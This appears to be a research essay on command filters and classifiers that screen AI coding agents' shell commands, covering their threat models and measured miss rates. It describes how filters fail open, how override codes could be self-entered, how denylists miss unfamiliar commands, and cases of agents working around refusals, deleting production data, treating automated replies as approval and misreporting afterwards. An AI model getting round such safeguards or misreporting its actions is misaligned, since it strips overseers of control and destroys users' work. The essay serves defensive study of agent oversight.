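# Accident-only threat models for AI agents' command filters, and whether they will survive more capable models

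## What a command filter does and what the accident-only assumption says

An AI coding agent is a program that connects a large language model to a computer, so that the model can carry out software tasks as well as describe them. The user types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its input. When the tool is the shell (the program through which people and software run commands on a machine), the input is a line of text such as `git status` or `npm test`. The agent software passes that line to the shell and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the model then produces another tool call. One request can set off dozens of these rounds. By default, every command runs with the user's permissions, so it can delete anything the user could.

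A command filter is software that inspects each command an AI agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it runs. Many deployments put one between the model and the shell because a bad command can destroy a week of work or a production database. A user can ask a chatbot to retry a bad answer, but as Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust*, a paper about a safety layer for agents, asking the model for another sample cannot undo a deletion or a leaked key.

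Anthropic gives a worked example in its reference for hooks, which are small programs that its coding agent, Claude Code, runs at fixed points in a session. The model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Claude Code holds the command back and sends it to the user's script, which finds the text `rm -rf` and returns a denial with a reason. Claude Code drops the command, shows the model the reason, and continues the session. (If the script returns nothing, the command still has to pass the ordinary permission checks.) The reason is meant to help the model do something more sensible next, but it also gives the model information about the filter, which it can use in more than one way.

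### Denylist, classifier, human approval and sandbox

The simplest command filter is a denylist, a list of command patterns to block. Any command that matches no pattern runs. The open-source tool dcg (Destructive Command Guard) works mainly this way. It allows `git checkout -b feature`, which only creates a new branch, and blocks `git checkout -- file.txt`, which throws away edits. Because a denylist has no access to the user's request, it treats a deletion the user asked for the same as one the agent came up with itself.

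A classifier, a model that judges whether a proposed action is dangerous or unauthorized, can tell those two apart, at least in principle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Under its rules, the request "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion, even one closely related to the goal. "Command filter" covers both denylists and classifiers, since both check a command before it runs.

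Human approval puts a person in the same position. Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files, and Anthropic makes the user responsible for reviewing what the agent proposes. Users accept 93% of the prompts. A careful reviewer would also accept most of them, because most proposed commands are harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove inattention. But Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop reading closely, and someone who approves prompts all day probably does read the later ones less carefully.

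A sandbox uses isolation enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what any command can reach. Unlike a command filter, it does not judge the command. In its permissions documentation, Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before an action, from the sandbox, which determines what the action can reach once it runs.

A filter and a sandbox therefore miss different things. A sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project directory also lets it run `git reset --hard` there, which wipes out uncommitted work. According to the documentation of *CC Safety Net*, another open-source filter for agents, this happens because the operating system registers only a write to a permitted path. Stanford's sandbox jai has the same gap in its "casual" mode, where a runaway deletion leaves the rest of the user's home directory intact but destroys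 the directory where the user started the agent. Yang adds the case of an agent that sends a customer database out over a network connection the sandbox allows. A filter might catch any of these, but it cannot limit the damage from a command it has let through.

### The assumption in its designers' words

A threat model defines which causes of harm a safeguard is meant to stop and which it is not. Jeffrey Emanuel wrote the first version of *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)* after seeing agents occasionally destroy hours of uncommitted work, and Darin Gordon made the first port to Rust. The documentation includes a three-sentence threat model, which "assumes the AI agent is well-intentioned but fallible" and gives the tool's purpose as catching "honest mistakes, not adversarial attacks". According to the remaining sentence, the filter runs with the same permissions as the agent's process. The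 wording is the same in the later release *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6*.

This is an accident-only threat model, which assumes that harmful commands come from mistakes by a well-meaning agent that does not try to get past the filter. In their list of limitations, Emanuel and Gordon acknowledge that a determined attacker can bypass the tool, and they name whole classes of action that it never inspects. The list also includes simple mistakes, such as a `git commit` that picks up the wrong files, where the command itself is safe but the commit contains something it shouldn't.

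What the phrase "honest mistakes" covers is less clear than it looks. Anthropic uses the same words for only one of four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behavior: the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes steps the user did not authorize.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
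- Prompt injection: instructions planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirect the agent to an attacker's ends.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes three cases that the company attributes to overeagerness. Agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. In another case, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.

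The example in the log that best fits an honest mistake began when a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic doesn't label this example by cause, and honest mistakes are hard to separate from overeager actions anyway. The branch deletion that Anthropic counts as overeager began with a misread instruction, which sounds a lot like a mistake.

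Still, the distinction matters to anyone who builds a filter. An agent that makes an honest mistake acts on a false belief, and its action would be fine if the belief were true. An overeager agent may be right about every fact and still go beyond what the user allowed. A refusal message such as "This command destroys uncommitted changes" corrects the mistaken agent, which thought there was nothing to lose. The overeager agent may already have known this, since it had decided that the changes were in the way, so it learns only that one particular command does not work here.

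The log contains a similar case. A deployment command failed a preliminary safety check, and the agent retried it with the check switched off. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests ill will, but the second command was a response to the safeguard, and the description "well-intentioned but fallible" does not obviously exclude such responses.

Other designers also include attacks in their threat models. Yang calls the agent "partially trusted" and "not adversarial by design", much like dcg, but lists five reasons it may produce unsafe actions: over-eager planning, invented paths or commands, ambiguous instructions, prompt injection through tool outputs, and misleading context constructed by an outside user. The last two involve an attacker, so Yang assumes a well-meaning agent in an environment that may be hostile, and AgentTrust also targets commands whose text disguises what they do. Yang's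 threat model covers all of Anthropic's four causes except a misaligned model. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* similarly guards against both a session that reads a password file "to save you a step" and a malicious line in an incoming security report.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* for its agentic workflows considers an adversary that may take over components such as containers and make them behave arbitrarily within their privileges. Arbitrary behavior includes adapting to whatever safeguard is in place. This threat model is stricter because it assumes the agent will adapt to the filter, whether or not the agent means harm.

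Designers assume that only accidents matter mostly because accidents are what people have seen. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behavior and honest mistakes because internal testing had given it specific examples of both. Yang writes that the most common incident is accidental harm, not a deliberate attack, but cites two test suites for agents, which can't show how often anything happens in real use. I think Anthropic's tuning decision was sensible given the evidence it had, but builders can't use that evidence to predict what the next model will do when the filter blocks one of its commands.

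### Three claims inside one assumption

The accident-only assumption contains at least three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

1. The intent claim: the agent intends no harm.
2. The independence claim: the agent's commands do not depend on the filter.
3. The familiarity claim: dangerous commands look like the ones the designer foresaw.

The independence claim needs a qualification, because filter designers want an agent to change its behavior when the filter suggests a safer command. For example, when dcg blocks a `git reset --hard`, it suggests `git stash`, which saves the changes first. The claim has to exclude only an agent that seeks the refused result by another route, or one that chooses its commands from the start based on what the filter will allow.

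Little of a filter's performance depends directly on the intent claim. If a model deliberately tries to destroy a repository with the usual command, without knowing that a filter exists, dcg blocks the command just as it would block a slip. Anthropic makes the same point about its classifier, where the defense is to block the action whichever of the four causes produced it. Good intentions matter mainly because they give some reason, though not a very strong one, to expect the other two claims to hold.

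The familiarity claim can fail even when the agent has no bad intent and is unaware of the filter. dcg allows new git commands until someone classifies them as safe or destructive, so a well-meaning agent can do damage with a new command while the filter works as designed. In a less obvious case from Anthropic's log, an agent prepared to post a script on GitHub's public snippet service to share it for debugging. The script might have been confidential, but a list of destructive commands would have no reason to include the posting command, because it deletes nothing.

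The independence claim can fail while the intent claim holds, as in this invented session. A developer asks an agent to fix a broken build. The agent correctly finds that stale files in a directory called `generated` are causing the failure, and proposes to delete the directory. The filter blocks the command with a note that recursive deletion outside temporary directories is dangerous. The agent reasons that the warning is meant to protect valuable files and that these are machine-made, so the developer would surely want them gone. It then looks for another way to empty the directory and runs a command that matches no pattern on the denylist. The build passes, but the command has also deleted a configuration file that the developer had edited by hand and never committed.

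The agent was pursuing the developer's goal, and it reports all of this in its closing message, including the refusal. But it issued the second command only because the filter refused the first, which makes the second command a workaround, an attempt to get a refused result by another route. Although the filter's log shows one dangerous command blocked, the developer has lost the same file that an unfiltered agent would have deleted one step earlier.

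The session also shows why the familiarity claim tends to fail once independence fails. The agent produced the kind of command the designer had anticipated until the refusal, and was then searching among commands the designer had not anticipated, because only those would run.

A filter's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Suppose it is 10% for commands that agents produce without reacting to the filter. If an agent makes up to three attempts at the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This figure is too low, because the agent has read the reason for each refusal and its next attempt isn't random. A miss rate from a fixed list of test commands is therefore good evidence about an agent that satisfies the independence claim, but rather poor evidence about one that doesn't.

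Three more terms describe ways a more capable model could break these claims. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to reward. It threatens the independence claim because a model that has learned to make tests pass by any means that works may treat a refusal as another obstacle, even without any intent to harm the user.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including safeguards and monitoring. It also threatens the independence claim, but earlier in a session. The agent in the invented session could react to the filter only after running into it. A model that already knows what such filters usually block can take that into account in its first command, and the log will then contain no refusal for anyone to notice. The knowledge is not harmful in itself, since a model might equally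 use it to stay well away from any action the filter would stop.

An agent is scheming if it covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply. Scheming is Anthropic's misaligned model with concealment added, and it directly contradicts the intent claim. The independence claim would probably be false too, because an agent that hides its aims always has a reason to find out what the filter blocks and to make its commands look ordinary.

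## What a filter built for accidents does well and where it depends on the assumption

A filter that only has to stop accidents can be fast and rarely interrupts harmless work, because it needs to recognize only the dangerous commands agents commonly produce and can let everything else through.

### A command's path through dcg

The agent software sends dcg each tool call before carrying it out. dcg immediately allows any call that doesn't go to the shell, such as one to the agent's built-in file editor. This limit is reasonable for a tool aimed at destructive shell commands, but it rests on the familiarity claim. An agent that overwrites a file with its editor can destroy the same work without dcg examining the edit.

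For a shell command, dcg removes the directory from the program's name, so that `/usr/bin/git` and `git` count as the same program. It then searches the text for keywords such as `git` and `rm`, and a command with no keyword runs without further analysis. According to the documentation of *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, this search clears more than 99% of harmless commands, and the target is to finish it in under a microsecond. Speed matters because the filter runs before every command, and a developer who notices the delay may remove it. The search also relies on the familiarity claim, because it assumes that every dangerous command contains a keyword on the list.

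If a command contains a keyword, dcg checks it against patterns. In the core rules for git and the filesystem, it tries 34 safe patterns, and any match allows the command. It then tries 16 destructive patterns, and any match blocks the command. If nothing matches, the command runs. The safe patterns come first so that a broad rule against `git checkout` does not block the harmless form that creates a branch.

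The rules suit accidental mistakes. dcg blocks `git push --force`, which can overwrite a colleague's commits, but allows `git push --force-with-lease`, which fails if the remote copy contains commits the user hasn't seen. It also blocks `git branch -D` but allows `git branch -d`, which deletes only merged branches. dcg separates the parts of a command that the shell will execute from the parts that are only data, so an agent can search a manual for the text `rm -rf` without triggering the filter. An agent that picks the wrong one of two similar commands gets a precise correction, and this is probably the most common situation such a tool has to handle.

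Outside git and the filesystem, coverage depends on the user. dcg comes with more than 50 rule packs, including ones for databases, cloud providers, backups and payment systems, but enables only the core, PostgreSQL and Docker packs by default. An agent can delete a Kubernetes namespace, which may hold an entire running application, unless someone has enabled the Kubernetes pack. So the familiarity claim has to hold for the person who installs the filter as well as for the people who wrote the rules.

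Some commands contain a program, such as `python -c` followed by a line of Python. Agents routinely write these without trying to hide anything, and a text search for shell commands would miss a deletion written in Python. dcg therefore looks for signs of embedded code, extracts the code, parses it into a syntax tree (a structured representation of the program) and compares the tree with patterns for destructive calls. If the embedded code is shell code, dcg sends each command in it back through the whole process. This makes the filter depend less on the familiarity claim, but it still recognizes only the destructive calls that somebody has listed.

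### When the analysis fails

By default, dcg limits the extraction of embedded code to 50 milliseconds, one megabyte and 10,000 lines. The whole check has a limit of 200 milliseconds, and if it takes longer, dcg logs a warning and allows the command. It also allows embedded code that it cannot parse, but it first checks any input it could not fully analyze against a short list of the most dangerous patterns.

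Engineers call this failing open. Emanuel and Gordon justify it in their documentation by saying that "a blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one". They also describe a "zero false negatives philosophy", under which a few extra prompts are acceptable but lost work is not. These principles conflict, and dcg applies them at different stages. It leans toward blocking if the analysis finishes, because its destructive patterns are broad, and toward allowing if the analysis doesn't finish.

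Failing open, which means allowing every command dcg cannot analyze, lets few additional accidents through. If the analysis fails for a share f of dangerous commands and dcg misses a share m of the rest, its overall miss rate is f + (1 − f)m. With f at one in a thousand and m at 10%, the overall miss rate is 10.09%, so failing open adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The calculation depends on the independence claim. An agent that deletes the wrong directory by mistake has no reason to do it in a command that takes a fifth of a second to analyze, so f should stay small. If the agent chooses its commands with the filter in mind, f is no longer a fixed property of the workload and could approach 1 without any change to the rules. A well-meaning agent that writes very long scripts could also raise f somewhat. For high-security environments, dcg has settings that block embedded code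 when parsing fails or time runs out. I expect few individual developers to turn them on, because they would notice the interrupted work more than the benefit.

### Stated limits and the power to lift a block

dcg's documented limits follow from these choices. It does not inspect the contents of script files the agent runs, and it does not intercept file changes or requests to online services made outside the shell. It also does not prevent the loss of commits that exist only on the user's machine. According to a note on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model can still get around a filter attached in this way.

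Claude Code sometimes disables dcg by accident when it rewrites its own settings file and removes the filter's entry. From then on, it runs commands without consulting the filter. Emanuel and Gordon recommend a check at shell startup that warns the user if the entry is missing. They also describe a test suite with more than 80 unit tests and hundreds of complete command scenarios. The tests confirm that dcg blocks what its rules cover, but the documentation gives no miss rate for commands that agents produced in real work.

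dcg also lets the user overrule it, as any usable filter must. A refusal can include a six-digit code, and entering that code creates an exception for the exact command in the same directory, which lasts 24 hours unless the user limits it to one use. The record of exceptions is readable only by the current user. That keeps other people on the machine out, but the agent normally runs as the current user, and the documentation describes no step that establishes whether a person or the agent entered the code. For Codex, dcg leaves the override instructions out of the message that the model receives. This removes a suggestion without removing the ability.

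An interactive mode that asked a person at the keyboard to approve blocked commands could close this gap. Docs.rs' *destructive_command_guard 0.5.4* lists a source file named `interactive.rs`, which suggests that such a mode exists. But the accompanying documentation doesn't describe interactive approval or a safeguard against an agent approving its own blocked commands. A builder who needs that safeguard would need to read and test the code before relying on it.

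dcg makes an exception when a git operation called a rebase fails partway. The usual recovery discards changes to files, which dcg would block, so agents used to stop and wait for a human. dcg now relaxes four of its rules while a rebase is unfinished, and a separate permit, valid for at most ten minutes, allows one such command. Hard resets and forced pushes stay blocked. The exception makes sense if agents get into failed rebases by accident, so it too relies on independence.

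### A static filter with an attacker in mind

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that also sits between agent and shell, but their threat model is adversarial, with an attacker who steers the agent through planted instructions or deceptive task descriptions. They assume that the deployment separately enforces file permissions, authentication and kernel-level isolation (the kernel is the operating system's core). CARE receives only the command and some information about the filesystem, not the user's request or the conversation.

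CARE begins by undoing common kinds of wrapping and encoding, so that it can analyze the command in a standard form. It then computes four scores between 0 and 1: how dangerous the command's function is, how sensitive the paths are that it touches, whether it matches a known attack pattern, and whether its structure is suspicious. The combined score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · function + w₂ · path + w₃ · pattern + w₄ · structure

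CARE allows commands that score below a lower threshold and denies those that score above an upper one. Between the two, it denies a command if a single source provides strong evidence of risk, and a language model judges the rest, with instructions to deny if uncertain. CARE also denies commands that it can't parse if they contain signs of high risk. dcg's short fallback list does something similar for embedded code, so the two differ there partly in degree. The larger difference is that dcg has no middle category for doubtful commands, which either match or are allowed.

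Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. It caught 167 of the dangerous ones (75.91%) and blocked 3 of the 329 harmless ones (0.91%), taking an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command. A simple filter with 22 text patterns caught 38 of the dangerous commands and blocked no harmless ones. That filter isn't dcg, and most of the dangerous commands came from collections of attacks, which dcg's rules for preventing lost work were not written to stop. Still, the comparison gives some idea of how much a short denylist can miss when the commands are unfamiliar.

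Most of CARE's advantage comes from analyzing what a command does and which paths it acts on. The version without the language model detected 75.91% of dangerous commands. Its detection rate fell to 42.27% without the analysis of function and to 52.73% without the analysis of paths. Even with both analyses, it missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, or about 24%.

Another experiment used 600 commands that a model generated when given malicious tasks. With CARE's rules alone in place, 224 of them (37.33%) both passed the filter and succeeded inside a test sandbox. Liu and colleagues fixed the commands in advance so that every filter faced the same input. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it measures only an agent that satisfies the independence claim, even though the threat model is adversarial.

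In a separate test of up to five turns, an agent could continue after refusals, but its tasks were harmless. With CARE, the agent completed 65.33% of them, the same share as with no filter, and met 4 refusals. With Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM that had caught more dangerous commands than CARE, it completed 49.33% and met 529 refusals. Granite Guardian also blocked 45.9% of the harmless commands in the main test. Developers would not keep a filter like that on for long, which helps explain why designers accept missing some dangerous commands to avoid false alarms.

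### Auto mode and the user's request

Unlike dcg and CARE, Claude Code's auto mode takes the user's request into account. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default starting mode on every plan in recent releases. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers, and only actions in the third reach the classifier.

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once, as do actions that match the user's own permission rules. On entering auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, for example a rule that allows every Python command.
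2. File edits inside the project directory run without a classifier call, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and file operations outside the project.

The middle tier depends on the familiarity claim in much the same way as dcg's decision to ignore the file editor does. It is safe if most dangerous actions come through the shell and someone reviews the edits before they take effect.

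The classifier checks third-tier actions in two stages. The first is fast, produces a single yes-or-no token, and is instructed to err toward blocking. The action runs unless this stage flags it, in which case a slower stage assesses the same material with written reasoning and can reverse the decision. In the March 2026 version, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and applied more than twenty default block rules. By default the classifier trusts only the current git repository, so the user has to declare any other servers or storage that count as internal.

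Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and tool results, so that a persuasive explanation cannot win approval for a bad action. An overeager agent might sincerely argue that the user would want a deletion, and a misaligned one might argue the same thing in bad faith. Removing the argument works against both, so this design choice would still make sense if the intent claim no longer held.

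Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. When it received the agent's text and the tool results, it performed worse on the set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen version has trouble with some honest mistakes. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a real search or invented it.

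Several other choices would help against a misaligned model even though Anthropic tuned the classifier to accidents. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action by its real effect, so it considers a script the agent wrote earlier together with the command that runs it. The block rules also cover disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. The classifier does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so it could stop a harmful action even if the model had concealed its aims, provided the action broke a rule. It would not stop a misaligned action that looked like ordinary work.

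A denial goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three consecutive denials or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. dcg's documentation describes no such limit. The stopping rule is useful precisely when the independence claim fails, because an agent whose commands did not depend on earlier refusals would be unlikely to be refused several times in a row.

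Auto mode also handles delegation, where one agent gives part of a task to another. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so anything it requests appears authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back. The later review can only add a warning.

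### What the classifier caught and what it missed

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The table gives the share of harmless actions it blocked in ordinary work (the false alarm rate) and the share of dangerous actions it allowed (the miss rate).

| Test set | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
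| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reduces interruptions but increases misses. It cut the false alarms on ordinary work from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through 39 of the synthetic attempts that the fast stage had flagged. On the overeager actions, the miss rate more than doubled. Anthropic could have caught more by shipping the fast stage alone, but that would have blocked roughly one harmless call in twelve, and many users would then have gone back to running without any checks.

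The 17% figure is the most relevant one for accidents, and it rests on very few cases. It corresponds to about 9 misses out of 52. (The 6.6% for the fast stage does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged over repeated runs.) The Wilson interval, a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a small sample, gives the range of true miss rates that would fit this result:

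(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or about 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher.

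In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would force-push or delete something, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for review), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. Anthropic reports that it tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

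Removing the agent's explanations cannot prevent these errors about consent, since the misleading evidence is in the user's own words.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unnecessary privilege agent defenses leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call it tested when the instruction to make the call appeared in the user's message. This is partly correct behavior, because users are entitled to ask for destructive things. But it makes the filter's quality depend on how precisely people write their requests.

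*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) offers a better way to measure this weakness. Its main test has 40 scenarios, each with four versions that keep the operation the same but change the authorization. A filter that responds only to the operation will give all four versions the same verdict, so it will get at least one wrong if the correct verdict changes with the authorization. Anyone who runs a classifier like Anthropic's could build a similar test from their own team's requests.

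Outside testing of auto mode produced much worse figures than Anthropic's. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. According to a summary of the test, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of 253 state-changing actions were file edits in the middle tier, which never reached the classifier, and every unsafe edit among them counted as a miss. The tasks were also deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted. The 81% therefore describes the whole permission system under the conditions that suit it least, and I would not treat it as measuring the same thing as Anthropic's 17%. The test does suggest that the middle tier is a real gap, because agents used file edits to get dangerous results that the designers expected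 to come from shell commands.

### The human reviewer as a comparison

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts and arguably a step backward for people who reviewed every action carefully. In March, Anthropic had not measured how many users were that careful and had only the 93% approval rate.

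Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by then but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. People evidently do push back when a question seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, so many users would not have been reviewing commands carefully without auto mode.

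Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed flat.

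Testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Both caught another 137, and neither caught the remaining 110. Requiring both approvals would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, so adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

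The human figure is probably too low for a developer protecting a real project. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own work at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do harm. I doubt this explains the whole gap, since ordinary fatigue would also be expected to cause the decline over a session. The classifier can catch a clearly dangerous command more easily than an overeager action that resembles reasonable problem-solving. Its 11% miss rate in this study is within the 9% to 30% range from March, so the study is not evidence that auto mode has improved since then.

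Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

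Some of the August results cover hostile actions as well as accidents. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the original attacks and a set Anthropic had never seen. That is fairly good evidence that a filter tuned to accidents can also stop many hostile actions. But Apollo supplied the attacks, so the result does not measure how well the filter stops a capable agent that searches for weaknesses during its own session.

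Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. The classifier explains little of this result, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. The day after the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was better than constant human approval but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous actions. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

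Since March, Anthropic has also addressed particular weaknesses in the classifier. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's current state, which helps with honest mistakes because it shows whether there is any work to lose. Sending code or secrets to an outside party now falls under a rule that the classifier is designed never to waive, even if the user appears to have agreed. For deletions and forced pushes, the classifier must still decide whether the user consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, but this is good advice only if they read more carefully than the testers did.

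## Checking whether agents stop when a command is refused

Both dcg and auto mode send a refusal back to the agent and let the session continue. The agent's next few commands then determine whether the refusal prevented any harm.

### Why a well-meaning agent keeps going

A refusal reaches the model in the same form as any other failure. Anthropic returns it as a tool result, so "this command deletes shared data" appears where a compiler error otherwise would. Coding agents are useful largely because they respond to errors by guessing at the cause and trying something else. To respond properly to a refusal, the model has to recognize it as somebody's decision, which also covers other commands with the same effect.

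Designers also want the agent to carry on after a refusal, because long tasks would rarely finish if every false alarm ended the session. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue, so after a false alarm it has to retry once and usually finds an alternative. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent to judge whether its alternative is a safer path or a way around the block. An agent that is confident about what the user wants may conclude that the filter misfired, and it will sometimes be right.

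In a long session, the agent may forget the refusal. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. An agent that forgets a refusal and repeats the deletion two hours later does the same damage as one that ignores the refusal at once, but a reminder might have stopped the forgetful agent.

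*Why Command-Line Filters Can't Stop AI Agents*, a blog post, relays another explanation from Idan Habler, a researcher at the security company Zenity. He says an agent treats a prohibition as one more input to its reasoning, which is directed by its goal. Habler was analyzing an incident at the startup PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment, used an unrelated credential it had found, and deleted the production database along with backups. Its written instructions prohibited destructive operations. The agent overrode an instruction to get past an ordinary error, but no filter had refused anything, so the case is close to a workaround but not quite one.

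### Reading a session log

A filter's record of blocked commands doesn't include successful workarounds, because the filter allowed them. Finding them requires the full transcript, with every tool call the agent made.

To check whether an agent stopped after a refusal, it is most reliable to start with what the refused command would have changed and for whom, then look through the rest of the session for any action with the same effect. Comparing the text of the commands works badly because a workaround usually looks different from the refused command, and a harmless correction can look almost identical to it.

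Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a failing test suite pass. The tests read a `customers` table with an outdated column, in a database that the whole team shares. The agent proposes to drop and recreate the table, and the filter refuses because the database is shared. The evaluator then checks whether colleagues lose the table's contents.

| What the agent does next | How to count it |
|---|---|
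| Reports that the table is out of date and ends its turn | Stopped |
| Asks whether it may drop the table, and waits | Asked |
| Creates a private database and runs the tests there | Chose a safer goal |
| Empties the shared table with a different command | Workaround |
| Saves a copy of the table, then drops it with a different command | Workaround |
| Sends the same command again | Repeat |

The saved copy makes the loss recoverable, but colleagues still lose the table while they are working, and nobody has agreed to that. If the refusal had said the table could be dropped after a backup, the same two commands would count as following instructions. An agent that repeats a refused command isn't using a workaround, because it hasn't tried another route, but it gives a classifier another chance to make a mistake.

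A session should count as "asked" only if the agent waited for an answer from someone entitled to give one and then followed it. In unattended sessions there may be no such person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security test where the model received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model often asked for permission before an attack and sometimes took this reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

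The agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined security tests in which models had broken the rules or gone outside the task. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described the behavior as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, often didn't mention the behavior either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning before these actions, because the model decides how much to write before each one.

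An admission in the transcript is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent stopped. OpenAI's long-running model did produce such an admission, writing plainly both to the user and in its reasoning that it was taking certain steps to get past a scanner.

Whoever reviews the session also has to follow it to the end, because OpenAI found that each step of a long run could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to something no one would have approved. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent after a refusal, the reviewer has to read that agent's commands too.

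The main measure is the retry rate, the share of refusals after which the agent tries again to get the refused result. It helps to compute it separately for correct refusals and false alarms. Getting around a false alarm does no damage, but it shows the same habit, and false alarms are much easier to collect. Even so, at auto mode's false alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary tool calls produce only about 40. If an agent stopped, asked or chose a safer goal after all 40, its true retry rate could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, 1 − 0.05^(1/40)).

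### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

Auto mode's miss rate on real overeager actions was 17%, so one attempt passes 17% of the time. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ = 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Three is a natural number to choose, because Claude Code stops the agent after three denials in a row. The stopping rule would thus come too late in 43% of such sessions. The 17% itself comes from a small sample, and the range of 9% to 30% that fits it turns into a range of 25% to 66% for three attempts.

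The 43% assumes an agent that always tries again. If m is the miss rate and r the retry rate, the chance that a dangerous action passes within three attempts is

m + (1 − m)r·m + (1 − m)²r²·m

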